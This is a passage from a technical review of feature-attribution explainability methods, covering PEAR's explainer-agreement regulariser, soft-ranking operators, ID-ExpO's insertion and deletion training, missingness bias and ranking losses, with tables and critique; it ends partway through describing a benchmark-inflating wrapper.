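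The ranking attack also minimises exactly the sum that R2ET is trained to maximise, so it tests the defence where it should be strongest. The choice of attack changed the result on the eighth dataset, a collection of retinal scans, where Chen and colleagues ranked 512 neurons in a late layer of the network instead of pixels. Full R2ET raised the overlap from 71.9% to 79.3% under the ranking attack, but lowered it from 77.7% to 70.9% under the distance attack.

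## Making explainers agree through soft ranking

Two explainers can rank the features differently for the same input. A loan applicant who gets one list of reasons from LIME and another from SHAP has no obvious way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate survey, 86% of participants said they settled disagreements with improvised rules or were unsure how to settle them.

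Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to prevent disagreement between explainers by changing the model. They added a training term, PEAR (post hoc explainer agreement regulariser), that rewards a network when two explainers rank its features alike. Ranks have no useful gradient, so PEAR uses a smooth version called soft ranks.

### Six agreement scores

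Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought that the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports Shapley values. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six scores. The table shows these scores, with k = 4, for the attributions (0.6, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1).

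| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explainers have in common | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both top k sets and have the same sign | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both top k sets at the same rank | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both at the same rank and with the same sign | 0.25 |
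| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order | 0.90 |

All six scores rank features by the absolute value of their attributions. Feature agreement is another name for top-k overlap, and pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Krishna and colleagues meant the last two of the six for a handful of features the user picks, but Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate them over all features.

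### Soft ranks

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so it becomes differentiable once the ranks are. Three features have six possible rankings: (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and so on. Plotted as points in space, these are the corners of a flat hexagon, and every other point of the hexagon is a weighted average of rankings. The general shape, for any number of features, is called the permutahedron. Blondel and colleagues define the soft ranks of a list of scores s as the point of this shape that lies nearest to −s/ε:

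soft ranks = the r in the permutahedron that minimises ‖r + s/ε‖²

The minus sign gives the largest score the smallest rank number. The number ε is the smoothing strength, and a larger ε gives smoother ranks. For the scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), the results are:

| ε | Soft ranks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 2, 3) |
| 0.3 | (1, 2.33, 2.67) |
| 1 | (1.57, 2.17, 2.27) |

At ε = 0.1, the soft ranks equal the true ranks because no two scores are closer together than 0.1. Below that strength, the soft ranks have no gradient, just like the true ranks, so they offer no advantage. At ε = 0.3, the second and third features share a gradient, so raising the third feature's score improves its soft rank and worsens the second's. The first feature's score is too far ahead to be affected, so its soft rank stays at exactly 1.

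Above ε = 0.6, all three features have a gradient, but the soft ranks are just −s/ε plus a constant. Shifts and changes of scale don't affect correlation, so when both attributions are smoothed this strongly, their soft Spearman correlation equals the Pearson correlation of the scores. The surrogate is then easy to train on, but it no longer measures rank agreement.

The right ε also depends on the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing ε by ten, so a fixed ε can heavily smooth one explainer's ranks and leave another's hard. The amount of smoothing can change during training as the attributions grow or shrink.

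Computing soft ranks takes little more computation than sorting. The algorithm sorts the scores, groups neighbours that are too close together, and shares out the ranks within each group. It finds the exact soft ranks and their exact gradient without repeated approximation.

Blondel and colleagues tested soft ranks by training a linear model to predict an ordering of labels on 21 datasets. Compared with training on the raw scores, training on soft ranks gave a better Spearman correlation on held-out data for 15 datasets, a similar correlation for four and a worse one for two. On a housing dataset, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.77. This is good evidence that training on soft ranks improves the exact Spearman correlation, though in a task where the correct ranking is known.

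### Other soft ranking operators

Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2019), in *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport*, treat ranking as a delivery problem in which each score is assigned to one of n numbered slots. A penalty spreads each score across several slots, and the score's soft rank is the average slot number. Finding the best split takes repeated passes over an n × n table, rarely more than 100 passes in their experiments. As with Blondel's method, weak smoothing recovers the true ranks but loses the gradient. Before ranking, Cuturi and colleagues standardise the scores and squeeze them into the range from 0 to 1 so that one smoothing strength suits every input.

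*SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) fills in a similar table in a single pass, with three lines of code. Row r gives each feature a weight that falls exponentially with the distance between its score and the r-th largest score. Each row sums to 1 but the columns may not, so the table is better for reordering a list than for reading off ranks.

A feature's rank is also 1 plus the number of features that score higher, and a smooth step can replace each of those comparisons. Older versions of this idea used logistic steps and had to compare every pair. Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, use a step made of two exponential curves:

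Lap(u) = ½e^u for u ≤ 0, and 1 − ½e^(−u) for u > 0

Here u is the difference between two scores divided by a smoothing width α. Once the scores are sorted, sums of exponentials can be updated from one feature to the next, so a running total replaces comparing every pair. With α = 0.1, the scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) get soft ranks of about (1.00, 2.18, 2.82). Soft ranks never become exact whole numbers, so some gradient always remains, however small.

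Struski and colleagues compared several operators by training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table shows how often the true class was among the classifier's top five predictions. One version of the loss rewarded the classifier only for placing the true class in the top five, and the other gave equal weight to placing it in the top one, two, three, four and five.

| Operator | Time grows with | Trained on top five only | Trained on top one to five |
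|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | n² × number of passes | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SoftSort | n² | 5.1% | 82.4% |
| LapSum | n log n | 86.8% | 87.1% |

SoftSort's 5.1% is what random guessing would achieve. LapSum and optimal transport score nearly the same, so LapSum's advantage is mainly in time and memory. Blondel's method, which like LapSum takes n log n time, matched the accuracy of optimal transport in an earlier CIFAR-100 test and trained in 21 hours instead of 29. Struski and colleagues left Blondel's method and SoftSort out of their speed tests, so it is unclear whether LapSum or Blondel's method is faster.

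Which operator performs best depends on the task and the tuning. When networks had to sort 15 images of four-digit numbers, Cuturi and colleagues' operator got the whole sequence right 12.6% of the time, against 12.2% for NeuralSort, an older operator. Prillo and Eisenschlos then raised the learning rate and the smoothing, and both SoftSort and NeuralSort reached about 25%. In Struski and colleagues' version of the task, LapSum reached 31.6% and NeuralSort 41.8%.

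The choice of soft-ranking method hardly matters for PEAR, because its datasets have six or seven features, but it would matter for images. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs a table of about 2.5 billion entries, and in Blondel and colleagues' tests, optimal transport ran out of memory at 1,000 features when training on batches of 128.

### The PEAR loss

PEAR adds two correlations to the prediction loss. If a and b are the attributions from the two explainers, p is Pearson's correlation and s is the soft Spearman correlation, then training minimises

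(1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ [μ s(a, b) + (1 − μ) p(a, b)]

λ sets the weight of agreement against accuracy, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign in front of λ, which would train the explainers to disagree. It also omits the means from the denominators of both correlations, so that two identical rankings of seven features would score 0.2 instead of 1. Both look like printing errors, since the trained models do agree more.

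Schwarzschild and colleagues include both correlations because each can miss differences that the other captures. The reordering in the earlier pair (10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) and (10, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) barely affects Pearson's correlation, but the pair's Spearman correlation is only 0.2. PEAR's ranks ignore signs, so attributions can also have matching ranks but very different values. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a pair with a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

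The PEAR paper does not report the smoothing strength ε. With ε = 1, the soft Spearman term would reduce to a Pearson correlation of the absolute attributions whenever the largest and smallest of them differ by less than 1. Some of PEAR's gain in rank agreement may therefore come from a term that does not measure ranks.

The two explainers also have to be differentiable, which rules out the usual versions of LIME and SHAP. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, which they describe as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the change in each feature. The two match when the network's gradient is constant along the path, so the researchers expected training to make the network more linear.

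### Agreement on new data and its cost in accuracy

They trained small networks on three tabular datasets and measured agreement on test data. On California Housing, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two trained explainers rose from 87% to 96%. With seven features, that is a rise from about 18 to about 20 of the 21 pairs.

The effect was larger for explainers outside the loss. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%. Schwarzschild and colleagues report gains on all six scores and for every pair of explainers they tested. The surrogate therefore transfers to new data, and to scores and explainers not included in the loss.

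The drop in accuracy depends on the dataset and on the mix of correlations. All the networks trained for agreement in this table used λ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Both correlations (μ = 0.75) | Pearson only | Soft Spearman only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 80.3% | 83.7% |
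| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 79.6% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy if the network still beats a linear model, since anyone willing to accept lower accuracy could use the linear model and explain it directly. Networks trained with both correlations pass this test on all three datasets. But on California Housing, the network lost half of its advantage over the linear model, and when trained with Pearson's correlation alone, it was less accurate than the linear model.

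### Junk features

Two explainers could also agree because both have become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding columns of random numbers, retrained the networks, and counted how often at least one junk feature appeared among an explanation's top five. A random ranking would place at least one junk feature in the top five over 98% of the time.

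With PEAR instead of ordinary training, the figure fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the Electricity data and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. Across six explainers and three datasets, it fell in 12 of 18 cases and stayed at zero in one. The five increases were all on California Housing, where SHAP's figure rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The paper's conclusion that PEAR does not corrupt explanations is therefore too strong for this dataset, which is also the source of its headline gains in agreement.

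The test rules out a complete breakdown, but it is easy to pass. Suppose both explainers ranked the real features in the same fixed order for every input and put the junk features last. They would agree perfectly and never place a junk feature in the top five, yet they would reveal nothing about individual predictions. A lower figure may also mean that the network itself relies less on the junk features, in which case the explainers are no better than before.

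### The drift towards linear models

PEAR made the networks more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues took planes through the input space, each containing three data points, and fitted a linear model to the network's output on each plane. As λ rose, the average fitting error fell and the contour lines of the output became straighter.

They then tested whether linearity alone would produce agreement and concluded that it would not. Networks trained with stronger weight decay and no PEAR term showed a similar fall in the error of the linear fit, but almost no gain in agreement.

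The conclusion holds in theory for some pairs of explainers. For the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher, while the gradient multiplied by the input is (2, 3), which ranks the second higher. But the experiment is a weak control. The error is in the units of the network's output, so a network that halves all its outputs halves its error without becoming more linear. Weight decay could easily have this effect because it shrinks weights. Measuring the error relative to the spread of the outputs would have distinguished a more linear network from one with smaller outputs.

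### Agreement without faithfulness

Two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a network's output jumps within a narrow band of incomes and is flat everywhere else. For an applicant above the band, the input gradient for income is zero. Integrated Gradients in practice averages gradients at a limited number of points, and if none of them falls inside the band, it also gives income a score of zero. The two explainers agree completely, although income decided the outcome.

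*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for models that detect disease in poultry, raises the related objection that several explainers or models can rank steady background noise in a recording highly, which can make a misleading feature look well supported. It adds that such scores do not test whether the agreement exceeds chance.

Conversely, explainers can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how explainers treat interactions between features and correlations among them. If a model uses income but not postcode, and the two are correlated, one version of SHAP gives postcode some credit because it carries information about income, and another gives it none because the model doesn't use it. Without changing the model, *GRANITE* divides the inputs into regions where interactions or correlations have little influence,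 so that the explainers agree within each region. Unlike PEAR, this doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the reader has to keep track of the regions.

The best argument for PEAR is that it may produce models for which these different questions have the same answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues value agreement as a sanity check and because it makes the choice of explainer matter less, but they do not claim that it makes a model more interpretable. Training for agreement preserves the second benefit but weakens the sanity check, since agreement between independent methods is reassuring partly because nobody arranged it. Agreement between LIME and SHAP, which were not in the loss, keeps more of its value as evidence than agreement between the two explainers that were.

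Even full agreement between explainers about one model may not carry over to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout to compare models that make the same predictions. Their attributions can still differ, and the paper traces the difference to the type of model. A bank that replaced a neural network with an equally accurate set of decision trees could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, however well the explainers agreed on each model.

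Consistency can still matter to the people who use explanations. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that educators tolerate some inconsistency from human teaching assistants but less from AI systems. It also reports that adversarial training made explanations less diverse, even though the training had no term for agreement between explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran no user study, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements about models trained with PEAR.

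## Softening the insertion and deletion tests

Insertion and deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour rather than with another explainer's output, which can agree with it even when both are wrong about what the model uses. Yoshikawa and Iwata's method, ID-ExpO (insertion/deletion metric-aware explanation-based optimisation), trains networks to score better on both tests. It follows ExpO's general approach but replaces the penalties with smooth versions of the two scores.

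### Adding and removing features in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced both scores for images. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the features with the highest attributions first. Deletion starts from the complete image and removes the same features in the same order. Each score is the model's average confidence in the class over the S steps:

Ins = (1/S) Σₛ f(mₛ ⊙ x + (1 − mₛ) ⊙ b)

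Del = (1/S) Σₛ f((1 − mₛ) ⊙ x + mₛ ⊙ b)

The mask mₛ is 1 for the s features with the highest attributions and 0 for the rest, and b supplies the replacement values. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

Suppose the insertion test divides a photograph of a dog into four patches and restores them one at a time, in the order an explanation ranks them. If the explanation ranks the head first, the model's confidence after each step might be 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average, or insertion score, of 0.80. If it ranks the head last, the confidences might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.35.

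The replacement values affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image to reduce sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from the surrounding pixels.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favours sharply concentrated heat maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that insertion favours the larger of two faithful masks when their values are close to 0 or 1. Using both scores does not always expose an oversized explanation. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same image, one of which highlights features the model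 clearly does not need. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and both have a deletion score of 0.118.

### Where the gradient disappears

A network's weights affect its insertion and deletion scores in two ways. They determine its confidence on each masked image, and this effect has an ordinary gradient. They also determine the attributions, which determine which features are masked. This second effect has no useful gradient, because the top s features stay the same until one of them changes places with a feature outside the top s.

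Training on the hard scores is therefore possible, but it would only change how the network reacts to the current masks. To let training change the attributions as well, ID-ExpO replaces the hard mask with a logistic curve of temperature T:

rₛ(φᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−T(φᵢ − tₛ)))

The threshold tₛ is halfway between the s-th largest attribution and the next largest. A feature with weight r is set to r times its original value plus (1 − r) times the replacement value.

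The explainer must be differentiable too. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model by least squares, and backpropagation can go through that fit, as it does in ExpO's fidelity penalty. With 200 masked versions of each image and a batch of 128, one weight update uses 25,600 masked images. Grad-CAM doesn't need this sampling, but training on its explanations requires second derivatives.

### How soft the mask is

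Yoshikawa and Iwata set the temperature separately for each example:

T = (number of distinct attribution values − 1) / (largest attribution − smallest)

This is the inverse of the average gap between neighbouring values, so multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the mask unchanged. That avoids the problem that a fixed smoothing strength causes for soft ranks.

If the attributions are evenly spaced, the features on either side of the threshold are half a gap away from it, so they get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. For eight features and s = 3, the weights are:

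| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft mask | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Four features have weights between 0.1 and 0.9, which is half the columns of an eight-column table but only 6% of an image with 64 patches. The approximation is worst at the start of the ranking. With s = 1 and eight features, the top feature appears at 62% strength, and the other seven have a higher combined strength.

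Uneven attributions can make the mask much softer. For attributions of 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the average gap is 3. With s = 2, the weights are 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, so the mask shows the last three features at about half strength instead of showing one of them and hiding the other two. Ties have a similar effect. Grad-CAM creates ties by setting negative values to zero, and when the threshold falls among several zeros, all of those patches appear at exactly half strength.

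These weights describe the mask, and the error in the score could be larger or smaller. For example, a network might recognise a patch at 38% strength almost as easily as at full strength. Yoshikawa and Iwata do not compare the soft and hard scores on the same explanations, so the approximation error is unknown.

### The full loss

ID-ExpO starts from a trained network and fine-tunes it to minimise

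prediction loss − λ₁ (1/S) Σₛ log f(Iₛ) + λ₂ (1/S) Σₛ [log f(Dₛ) − log f(x)] + λ₃‖φ‖²

Iₛ and Dₛ are the soft-masked images for insertion and deletion. The last term keeps the attributions from growing without limit as training separates important features from unimportant ones.

The logarithms make training numerically stable but add a second approximation. Averaging logarithms amounts to using a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and so gives a lower bound on the soft score. This helps with insertion, where training raises the bound. Deletion training lowers it, which doesn't guarantee a lower score. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.0001 have a geometric mean of about 0.01, while 0.3 and 0.3 have one of 0.3. The deletion loss is therefore lower for the first pair, even though its average confidence is higher (0.45 versus 0.30).

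Yoshikawa and Iwata tried two other deletion terms, one of which left out log f(x). They kept the version above because it gave the best balance between accuracy and the two scores.

### Results on the hard scores

The image experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of photographs with ten classes each. In both training and testing, insertion and deletion stopped after the top 30% or 50% of pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata chose their settings by accuracy and hard scores on validation images, and reported hard scores on separate test images. The results are therefore a proper test of transfer, even though the approximation error is unknown.

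ID-ExpO gave the best insertion and deletion scores for LIME on both datasets and for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, but not for Grad-CAM on STL-10. With the 50% limit, accuracy was similar to or slightly lower than that of the other methods. With the 30% limit, accuracy fell further, which Yoshikawa and Iwata attribute to forcing the network to classify images from too few pixels.

They also compared each explanation before and after fine-tuning, using Grad-CAM on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images:

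| Fine-tuning | Both scores improved | Mixed | Both worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 35.3% | 6.9% |
| ExpO stability penalty, adapted to images | 41.9% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| ExpO fidelity penalty, adapted to images | 38.7% | 53.6% | 7.7% |
| Prediction loss only | 34.6% | 54.3% | 11.1% |

ID-ExpO improved both scores for 58% of the images, but ordinary fine-tuning did so for about a third, so the gain attributable to ID-ExpO is 23 percentage points. ID-ExpO failed to improve both scores for about four images in ten.

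On six tabular datasets with 12 to 77 features, ID-ExpO again had the best insertion and deletion scores for both LIME and KernelSHAP. Accuracy stayed similar or fell slightly with LIME, and in some cases fell more with KernelSHAP, perhaps because the explainer's very small weights made the least-squares calculation unstable. The soft mask is a cruder approximation when there are few features, but it was evidently still good enough to train on.

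The tabular attributions also tended to become larger. Yoshikawa and Iwata think this makes explanations easier to read, because the important features stand out. But LIME's attributions measure how much the output changes when features are masked, so larger ones may only mean that the network now reacts more strongly to masking. Neither the hard nor the soft mask depends on the overall size of the attributions.

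### Sensitivity-n

Yoshikawa and Iwata also measured sensitivity-n to check whether ID-ExpO had improved only the scores it trained on. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced this property. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the change in output when all n are removed.

Summed attributions usually cannot equal the change in output for every number n of removed features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it sees at least one of a dog's two ears. Removing one ear changes nothing, so each ear's attribution must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two attributions must sum to 1. The 2017 paper proves that the gradient-based and occlusion methods it studies satisfy the property for all n only if the model behaves linearly. In practice, researchers remove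 random sets of n features and correlate the summed attributions with the changes in output.

Yoshikawa and Iwata removed four random patches at a time. ID-ExpO improved the correlation on both image datasets, but the ExpO penalties did not. This evidence is useful because the test removes random sets of patches instead of following the ranking, and it uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. But the test still masks patches, so training may mainly have changed how the network reacts to masks.

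### Missingness bias

Masked images don't look like the photographs a network normally trains on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 often predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions had little to do with the remaining content.

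This bias can make removal tests uninformative. Jain and colleagues removed a ResNet's most important image patches according to four rankings: LIME for the ResNet itself, LIME for another ResNet, LIME for a different type of network, and a random ranking. The ResNet's predictions changed about equally fast with all four. After they retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out at random, removing patches according to its own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest.

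Training on masked images can make the insertion and deletion tests more informative, but it also changes the scores directly. If a network learns to recognise a dog from a few patches, its insertion score rises even if the explanation stays the same. Its deletion score should get worse, because the network stays confident for longer as patches are removed. General robustness to masking therefore cannot easily explain an improvement in both scores.

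Yoshikawa and Iwata argue that ID-ExpO handles the bias naturally, because its regularisers evaluate the network on masked images, much like training with random masks. They also argue that ID-ExpO won despite the bias, which should favour the competing methods because a network that is sensitive to masking changes its prediction sharply even when the masked pixels are unimportant.

A network that is sensitive to masking gets a good deletion score but a poor insertion score, because its confidence stays low until most of the image is restored. Only the insertion term resembles training with random masks. The deletion term trains the network to lower its confidence when certain patches are missing. The network may do this because it has come to rely on those patches, as intended, or because it has learned to react to the mask.

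The shape of a mask can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a task where the class is which side of the image an object is on. If the mask always covers the object, a network trained on masked images can read the class from the mask's position. A constant replacement colour makes this easy because it leaves the mask's outline visible. ID-ExpO trains on masks made from the explanation for the correct class, so this leakage is possible there too.

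The ExpO comparison partly controls for exposure to masked images, because the two ExpO versions adapted to images also train on randomly masked images. They improved both scores for 42% and 39% of the images, only slightly more than the 35% for ordinary fine-tuning, so exposure to random masks seems to explain little of ID-ExpO's gain. The stability penalty is the closer control because it pushes the network's confidence on each masked image towards its confidence on the complete one. Together with the prediction loss, this trains the network to classify masked images correctly. Unlike ID-ExpO, however, neither penalty uses masks that depend on the explanation.

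Yoshikawa and Iwata do not report results from training on the two scores with hard masks. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from changing the network's reaction to masks rather than its attributions.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, use random masks in a similar way to evaluate explainers. They fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs masked at random, independently of any explanation, and remove no more of the input in testing than in fine-tuning. To check the method, they degraded explainers by known amounts, which gave them a correct ranking to compare against. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier removal tests, one of which sometimes rated random explanations above correct ones.

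Differences in confidence also complicate comparisons between networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion curves from two models are not directly comparable unless their outputs have the same calibration, so it rescales the scores. The same problem applies to a network before and after fine-tuning, which is in effect two models. ID-ExpO's loss explicitly raises the confidence on complete images, which could raise the insertion score without changing the ranking.

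A removal score can improve while the original network stays frozen. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*) studied a brain-scan classifier that tended to predict "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, even with the tumour still visible. They measured this bias by comparing how often the model predicted each class on masked and complete images. To correct it, they trained a linear function, Wz + b, of the network's outputs z to make predictions on masked images match those on complete ones. LIME and SHAP then had better sufficiency scores on the brain scans. The correction cannot change which features the network detects, so better removal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the network has begun to use different features.

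### Training the explainer instead of the classifier

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network to produce the attributions. Because training cannot change how the classifier reacts to masks, any improvement must come from a better ranking.

They also smooth the ranking differently, spreading each feature across several positions, as optimal transport does for soft ranks, and adding random noise so that training explores other orders. Adding up each feature's weights for the first k positions gives a soft mask for the top k features. The mask's weights always sum to k, whereas ID-ExpO's sum to 1.3 when k is 1 and there are eight evenly spaced features.

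Ranking single pixels this way would take too much computation, so Schinagl and colleagues rank regions of the image during training. This also helps prevent the explainer from learning pixel patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The risk remains, however, because the classifier is fixed and keeps its missingness bias. Schinagl and colleagues report better insertion and deletion scores than earlier explainers, with the clearest visual improvement on vision transformers. Their approach is a better choice than ID-ExpO for explaining an existing model, since ID-ExpO aims to produce a model that standard explainers can describe more accurately.

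### A ranking loss for a search over regions

Some explainers find important regions by a step-by-step search, which has no formula to smooth. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train on one called LIMA. It divides an image into regions, starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the region that gives the highest total of three scores:

- **Consistency:** the model's confidence in the class when it sees only the selected regions.
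- **Collaboration:** one minus its confidence in the class when those regions are missing.
- **Confidence:** how certain the model is overall when it sees only the selected regions.

During training, the search stops when consistency reaches 0.7. Consistency is the height of an insertion curve, and one minus collaboration is the height of a deletion curve, so the search is for an order that scores well on both insertion and deletion.

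Jiao and colleagues want the model to use the same parts of an object when the image is flipped or otherwise transformed. They run the search on the original image, transform the resulting list of regions along with the image, and use that list as the target. Their Submodular Ranking Loss then checks each step of the search on the transformed image. If q(r*) is the total score after adding the target region and q(r) is the score after adding another candidate, the loss averages

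max(0, q(r) − q(r*) + δ)

over all steps and candidates. With a margin δ of 0.1, a target score of 1.5 and rivals at 1.30 and 1.45, the losses are 0 and 0.05. A second term penalises the model if the complete target list does not bring consistency above 0.7 by the same margin.

The target list fixes which masked images to compare, so the loss needs only the model's outputs on those images and has an ordinary gradient. If every ranking loss is zero, the search on the transformed image would choose the same regions in the same order, although it might stop earlier. This guarantee is weaker in practice because Jiao and colleagues consider only four candidates at a time to save computation. They also apply the loss only once every 20 training steps, and only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

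The table gives their results on a 100-class version of ImageNet for two sizes of vision transformer. GC and CGC are earlier methods that train gradient-based heat maps to be consistent.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Baseline | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B | GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B | CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
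| ViT-B | Submodular Ranking Loss | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L | Baseline | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L | Submodular Ranking Loss | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

These gains are large, but Jiao and colleagues calculate insertion and deletion along LIMA's own search path, using the same consistency and collaboration scores that appear in the loss. The results therefore show that training improved the search it targeted, but not that other explainers became more faithful. For Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explainer, the paper reports only how well the heat maps match the labelled object. On ViT-B, one of the two matching scores rose from 0.740 to 0.750 and the other fell from 0.866 to 0.864. Both rose on ViT-L, but CGC did slightly better.

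The stability figures are also hard to interpret. The score is the overlap between the regions LIMA selects before and after a flip, divided by their combined area, with a penalty if that area exceeds two thirds of the image. On ViT-B, training reduced the selected area from 55% of the image to 31%, according to one of the paper's tables (others give 37% and 24%). Two randomly placed regions would score about 0.08 after the penalty if each covered 55% of the image, and about 0.18 with no penalty if each covered 31%. Much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 could therefore come from smaller regions rather than more consistent ones.

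Removing parts of the search score showed that this surrogate can also worsen the measure it stands in for. Training with consistency alone lowered ViT-B's insertion score from 0.45 to 0.28, even though insertion is the average of consistency along the path. This may be because the ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so the model can satisfy it by becoming less confident about the rival regions without becoming more confident about the target ones.

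Accuracy on unusual or altered images is evidence that does not depend on LIMA. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-B's accuracy was 40.9% with the ranking loss, 39.1% with CGC and 36.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. On rotated, cropped, stretched and rescaled ImageNet photographs, the ranking loss raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. These gains fit the claim that the model relies on the object more consistently. But training on partly blacked-out images could also make a classifier more robust, and Jiao and colleagues do not compare their method with fine-tuning on randomly blacked-out regions.

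## When faithfulness scores rise without better explanations

A surrogate can follow its target score perfectly and still fail, because the score may rise without any change in the explanations. Yoshikawa and Iwata guarded against this by also evaluating ID-ExpO with a score they had not used in training. The risk is clearest with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the standard removal-based scores for text explanations.

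### Keeping or deleting the highlighted words

Explanations of text classifiers usually highlight words, and researchers call the highlighted set a rationale. It may come from a person, from a network trained to select words, or from the top k words of an attribution. If p(x) is the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

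sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive. If deleting the words highlighted by an explanation lowers this to 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the model is 65% confident when given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

Subtracting the second score from the first gives p(r alone) − p(x without r). The confidence on the full text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the model's confidence on two incomplete texts, which may never occur in ordinary use.

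Human rationales, the words that people mark as evidence, do not necessarily score well. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that their scores varied with the model, and that sufficiency could be worse for more accurate models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested human rationales on six datasets with four language models. Good sufficiency did not predict whether a model could learn to pick out the rationale's words, or whether training on rationales improved its classifications. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures how much the words outside the rationale affect the prediction. Across tasks, BERT tended to lose confidence when it saw only the rationale, while ModernBERT tended to gain it. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the two models may react differently to text with its linking words missing.

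### A wrapper that inflates the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores without improving any explanation. Their method exploits the fact that incomplete texts are easy to recognise:

1. Take a trained classifier and an explainer, and highlight the top 10% of words in every training text.
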